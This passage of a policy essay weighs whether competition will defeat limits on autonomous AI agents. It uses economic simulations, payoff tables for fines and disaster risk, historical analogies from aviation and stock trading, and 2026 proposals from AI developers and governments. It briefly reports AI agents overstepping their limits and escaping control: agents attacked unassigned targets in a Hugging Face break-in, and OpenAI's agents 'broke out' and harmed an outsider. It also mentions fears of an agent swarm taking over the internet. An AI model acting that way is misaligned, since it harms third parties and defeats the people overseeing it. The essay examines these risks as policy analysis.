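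$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}\,(A\,L_H)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\,\big[A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big]^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is capital's share of output. AI tools help $A$ grow by making each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. Agents do research on their own, so the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people. Nobody knows how capable agents will be, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times over the period 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, such as 1 to 10 for $\omega$.

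| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's. A few extreme runs raise that average a lot, including some in which the agent economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. If the two economies grew at their median rates of 4.6% and 2.0% a year, Agent World's would be only about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's after 20 years. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World's economy ended up larger.

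Sytsma then estimated how much the benefits his model leaves out, such as safety, would have to be worth to justify staying with tools. The threshold is between 1.2 and 2.8 times the whole output of 2025, depending on how much the planner dislikes risk, and Sytsma calls it "relatively modest". Less than three years' output can make up for losing an economy three and a half times larger mainly because the planner discounts the future.

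Sytsma discounts at 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. In that year the agent economy produces, on average, about 5.3 times the output of 2025, and the tool economy about 1.5 times. The difference, 3.8, shrinks to about 0.8 after discounting. The earlier years add less than one might expect, because in most runs the agent economy pulls away only after 10 or 15 years. Risk aversion lowers the figure further. A cautious planner gives little weight to a small chance of a very large boom, so the most cautious planner asks for 1.2 and the least cautious for 2.8.

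The result therefore depends heavily on the 8% rate. The British Treasury normally discounts public projects at 3.5%, and at that rate the dollar in 2045 would count for 50 cents. The end date matters too. Sytsma calculates that if the difference in growth continued after 2045, the safety benefits would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times current output.

Whether even the lower threshold is modest depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out all output, and only output up to 2045 counts. On the least cautious planner's figures, Agent World is worth about 15 times the output of 2025, so a restriction costing 2.8 times that year's output would have to remove a nearly one-in-five chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Most people would also count the lives. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which for 340 million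 Americans comes to over 100 times the country's annual output. A restriction that removed a 3% chance of killing everyone would then repay its cost. Sytsma suggests that preventing extinction might be worth an infinite amount, but this goes too far, since it would justify giving up almost anything, including the tools.

Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, so his figure is close to the most that a restriction could cost over the period. Some of his other assumptions also favour agents. Growth in Tool World depends on the human population, which grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% later, and he says this makes the agents' advantage unsurprising. Tool World also represents narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World represents general intelligence at or above the human level, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting systems act. Neither world includes a system like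 Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent and general but would only answer questions. If such a system made a researcher ten times as productive, instead of at most 1.9 times, forbidding agents would cost less than Sytsma's figures imply.

The gain is also concentrated in research. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth improves only marginally. When they make up over 90%, the agent economy is growing more than 30 percentage points faster by 2045. Part of this is correlation, because computing power cheap enough to fill laboratories with agents will also fill factories with them. Even so, most of the modelled gain comes from futures in which AI does nearly all the research, and these are the futures that people who fear losing control of AI would most like to prevent. A rule that let agents book holidays and fix bugs but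 kept them a minority among researchers could still prevent most of the gain.

RAND thanks several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, and says donors have no influence over its findings. Tallinn had made the competitive argument to Karnofsky in 2011, but his argument was about rival groups, and Sytsma's model contains only one economy.

### Two firms and a fine

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each must choose between giving its staff AI tools and replacing its staff with agents. Each figure is invented and shows the profit of the firm that makes the choice in its row.

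| | Rival uses tools | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses tools | 10 | 4 |
| Firm uses agents | 15 | 8 |

A firm earns more with agents whatever its rival does. It earns 15 instead of 10 if the rival keeps to tools, and 8 instead of 4 if the rival adopts agents. Both firms therefore adopt agents and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept to tools, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

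Suppose a regulator charges an expected penalty $F$ to any firm that uses agents. A firm prefers tools to agents if $10 > 15 - F$ when its rival uses tools, and if $4 > 8 - F$ when its rival uses agents. A penalty above 5 meets both conditions, so tools become the best choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 4.5, one firm uses agents and earns 10.5 after the penalty, while the other uses tools and earns 4.

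The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 50 to deter offenders, which is more than three times the best profit in the table. A fine that large won't deter a firm that can't pay it.

The firms might restrain themselves without a regulator if they compete year after year and can see what the other is doing. Each could keep to tools until the other switches, and then use agents for good. If a firm values next year's profit at $\delta$ times this year's, it will stick to the arrangement when

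$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 15 + \frac{8\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

If a firm could cheat for three years before its rival noticed, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.89. The longer it takes to detect cheating, the more patient the firms have to be. Neither firm will be patient if it expects the winner of the next two years to take the whole market.

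A foreign rival is harder to deal with, because the home regulator can't fine it. The rival will use agents, so the home firm earns 4 with tools or $8 - F$ with agents, and a penalty $F$ above 4 is enough to hold it to tools. In that sense competition doesn't defeat the rule. But the home firm then earns only 4, compared with 10 if both firms had kept to tools or 8 with no rule, while the foreign firm earns 15. The home firm will complain to politicians about this.

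The regulator could respond by applying the same penalty to every service sold in its country, wherever the seller is based. A foreign firm that earns most of its money there would then face the same financial trade-off as a domestic firm. This would not work for foreign armies, which don't depend on access to the regulator's market.

The payoffs also favour restriction by assuming that two firms with agents earn less than two firms with tools, as they might if agents mostly helped firms take each other's customers. Sytsma's agents, however, produce far more in total. If two firms with agents earned 12 each, both would be better off than with tools, and a regulator would have no dilemma to solve. It would have to justify a restriction by harm to other people, and the penalty needed to deter a firm whose rival uses agents would double, from 4 to 8.

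### When the danger does the work of a fine

A fine may be unnecessary if agents are dangerous enough to put off the firms that would use them. Shah argued this in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer, in the comments on Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Dai was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed agents and the alternatives. He pointed out that agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while the designer of any alternative has to achieve both efficiency and safety. He thought the alternatives "may end up approximating goal-directed agent anyway due to competitive pressures".

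A company might sell an assistant that asks permission before each step, which customers find tiresome. The next version might ask at every fifth step, and the one after that only before spending money. Each version would be a little more useful than the last, and the company would end up with an agent without anyone having decided to build one.

Shah mostly agreed with Dai's points and said that this one had changed his view significantly. He still hoped the danger would put people off agents, unless they misjudged it or were racing one another.

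We can use the two-firm game to check when Shah's argument works. Suppose agents bring a 6% chance of a disaster that would cost each firm 100, and the chance is the same whether one firm uses them or both do. Each firm then expects to lose 6 if either uses agents.

| | Rival uses tools | Rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses tools | 10 | −2 |
| Firm uses agents | 9 | 2 |

Replacing the disaster with a fine of 6 would change only the top right corner of the table, where the restrained firm would earn 4 instead of −2. Only the firm that uses agents pays a fine, while the disaster also harms its rival. With the disaster, a firm will keep to tools if it expects its rival to, since 10 is more than 9, and will use agents if it expects its rival to, since 2 is more than −2. The firms therefore need reliable evidence about each other more than they need a fine.

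This arrangement breaks down if a firm misjudges the chance of disaster. A firm that put it at 2% would expect a payoff of 13 from using agents while its rival used tools, so it would switch to agents. The right-hand column shows the race that Shah worried about, in which a firm joins in because holding back no longer protects it.

The incentive to race depends on the assumption that two firms' agents are no more dangerous than one firm's. If each firm's agents could go wrong independently, the second firm would add about 5.6 percentage points to the chance of disaster. It would then lose more by joining than the 4 it stood to gain, so it would keep to tools even after its rival had switched to agents. Failures are likely to be independent if the danger comes from one firm's carelessness, but if it comes from training methods that all the firms share, their agents are likely to fail in the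 same circumstances.

A firm can lose no more than it owns, so the risk of a disaster that kills millions deters its shareholders no more than the risk of ordinary bankruptcy. This is the most extreme form of the external cost that Grace conceded.

Dai also raised a drawback of restriction besides lost profits. Systems that keep a human in the loop inherit people's vulnerability to corruption and manipulation, and their difficulty coordinating. Shah answered that an agent's goal also has to come from humans, so it would have the same weaknesses. Dai replied that the goal might come from an idealised version of human judgement. Shah accepted that an agent with such a goal could solve the problem, but he wasn't sure that a system without goals could.

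### Do firms hold back anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much less worried about races between companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, like electricity, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. They expect firms to avoid AI they can't control, since it would make too many errors to be profitable. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, have raced to the bottom on safety. They did so because they could leave other people to pay for accidents, and they stopped when regulators made them pay.

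Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious, published a good deal about its safety and led the market. Cruise expanded faster, but California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. They think Cruise's poor safety record helped cause its commercial failure.

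This is good evidence about cars, but it may not apply to AI agents. A crash happens in public, the car has a number plate, and one injury was enough to bring the regulator in. An agent that leaks data or manipulates customers may leave no such trace, and Jenner and Treutlein feared that small accidents wouldn't come before a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, where no authority above the competitors can penalize them for harm.

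Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favor AI systems that are good at replacing people and gaining influence, whatever their makers intended. Evolution needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because companies will build many kinds, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. In his view, companies and armies that hand over more control to AI will tend to beat those that hand over less. His argument doesn't depend on anybody being reckless, since careful firms would be driven out by their competitors.

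But a regulator can change which systems succeed, as California did with Cruise. Hendrycks recognises this and proposes limits on what AI agents may do, along with institutions that encourage cooperation. So he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that rules can work, but disagrees with them about whether governments will impose rules before firms that show restraint lose to their competitors.

### A rule that held and a rule that gave way

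Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, and in 2017 the bank UBS estimated that flying without pilots could save airlines more than $35 billion a year. American and European rules still require two pilots on large passenger jets. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, but in 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded from a research project that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two at the controls.

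Regulators have loosened the rule before. Airlines used to carry a navigator and a flight engineer, and dropped them as instruments improved. In 1981 a US presidential panel found that two pilots could fly the new jets safely without an engineer. Regulators have let airlines replace cockpit crew with automation, but only after somebody had made the case that it was safe.

For years, American rules prevented one market from filling an order at a worse price than another was displaying. Faster electronic markets therefore had to wait for the human specialists on the New York Stock Exchange's floor, who could take many seconds to respond. In 2005 the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), decided to protect only prices that a trader could get immediately and automatically, so prices that depended on a specialist's response lost their protection. According to the SEC's *Concept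 Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the Exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, and its average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7.

The pilots' rule had several advantages that the specialists lacked. Removing a pilot saves wages but doesn't make the plane any faster, so the argument from Amdahl's law has little force. Passengers share the risk, and just over half of respondents to the UBS survey said they would be unlikely to board a plane without a pilot. An airline also can't avoid the rule by moving abroad, because its planes have to land where the rule applies. In share trading, by contrast, the person was the slowest step, and customers wanted speed and could instantly send their orders elsewhere. The specialists' supporters also could not point to a disaster that the specialists had prevented.

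After the crash of 2010, the SEC required brokers to put automatic limits on the orders their systems send. In 2013 it fined Knight Capital $12 million under that rule over a malfunction that had cost the firm more than $460 million. The loss was a far larger penalty than the fine, as Shah would expect. Other firms kept using automated trading, and the SEC limited it without asking them to stop.

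### The politics of slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and wants governments to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because agents had attacked targets that nobody had set them in the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act as agents in any coherent way.

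He thought that if developers spent an extra year or two on safety before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. Sytsma roughly estimates what that time would cost. In his median run, getting agents that can multiply themselves one year sooner is worth about 60% of annual output. A two-year delay would therefore cost about 1.2 times annual output, as much as his most cautious planner would pay for safety.

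In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, lists what he wants in federal law, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help to develop the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. He would also rather block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap computing power, though he doesn't propose any values.

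The waiting period restricts agency without restricting intelligence. The new model is as capable as ever, but for two or three months nobody may use it for one particular kind of work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short, having already argued that the industry has to stop, not just slow down a little. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the time Amodei said he wanted.

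The longer a restriction delays American laboratories, the more foreign competition matters. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, an American law that delayed six generations of models by 60 to 90 days each could use up the whole lead. The loss might be smaller, because older models could continue doing research during the delays. Diario TI reports that Amodei would combine the law with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. He rejects a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

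The American companies are visibly competing too. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes a warning to investors in Anthropic's stock-market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also quotes Amodei saying in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic causes some of the pressure it complains of, because its racing to superintelligence induces others to race.

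Tech Trenches complains mainly about verification. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders can't confirm the delay, and the company decides what counts as exempt safety work. Amodei's remedy is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. He also recognises that rivals will find it hard to agree to hold back. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety. Some of his critics instead distrust the people who would oversee the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told readers that the plan aligns the AI but not the officials holding the off switch, and that it lets the large laboratories write the rules.

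UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours with their own proposal, the flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people. So by early December, two of the leading developers were asking for some kind of legal limit.

At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI", short for superintelligence, is his preferred name for AI.

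He has nonetheless agreed to talk to China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which match closely except that Washington writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods would be a small step towards the evidence that rivals need about each other, though it falls well short of letting each side watch the other run the tests.

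After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced something closer to a restriction on agents. He said the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official news agency was less specific, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

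If the agreement holds, it will be remarkable that rivals restrained autonomy where speed is most valuable. But Bessent described no inspections, and the meanings of "major" and "involved" are unclear. The American targeting doctrine revised in April lets AI start an action while a person monitors it, and it might already comply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over AI chips remain unresolved and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

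### What the sides now dispute

Neither side needs to deny that agents pay. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about quantities.

| Disputed quantity | What would favour a restriction | What would favour the view that competition wins | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | Very capable tools deliver most of it | Agents make the economy several times larger, and each year of delay is costly | Sytsma's simulations, which assume safe agents and weak tools |
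| Who bears the harm | The firm that uses the agent, soon and in public | Everybody else, after the firm is bankrupt | Cruise lost its permits after one injury; OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, an outsider |
| Number of rivals | A few laboratories under governments that can fine them | Many developers in many countries, all months apart | By Amodei's estimate, American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months at most |
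| Ease of verification | Outside evaluators can see training runs, and states can check each other | Developers and states can cheat for years unnoticed | Anthropic alone sets the dates of its own delay; Bessent announced no inspections |
| Time available | Decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Months: in September Amodei feared a swarm able to take over the internet within six to 12 | OpenAI's agents broke out in July and did little economic damage |
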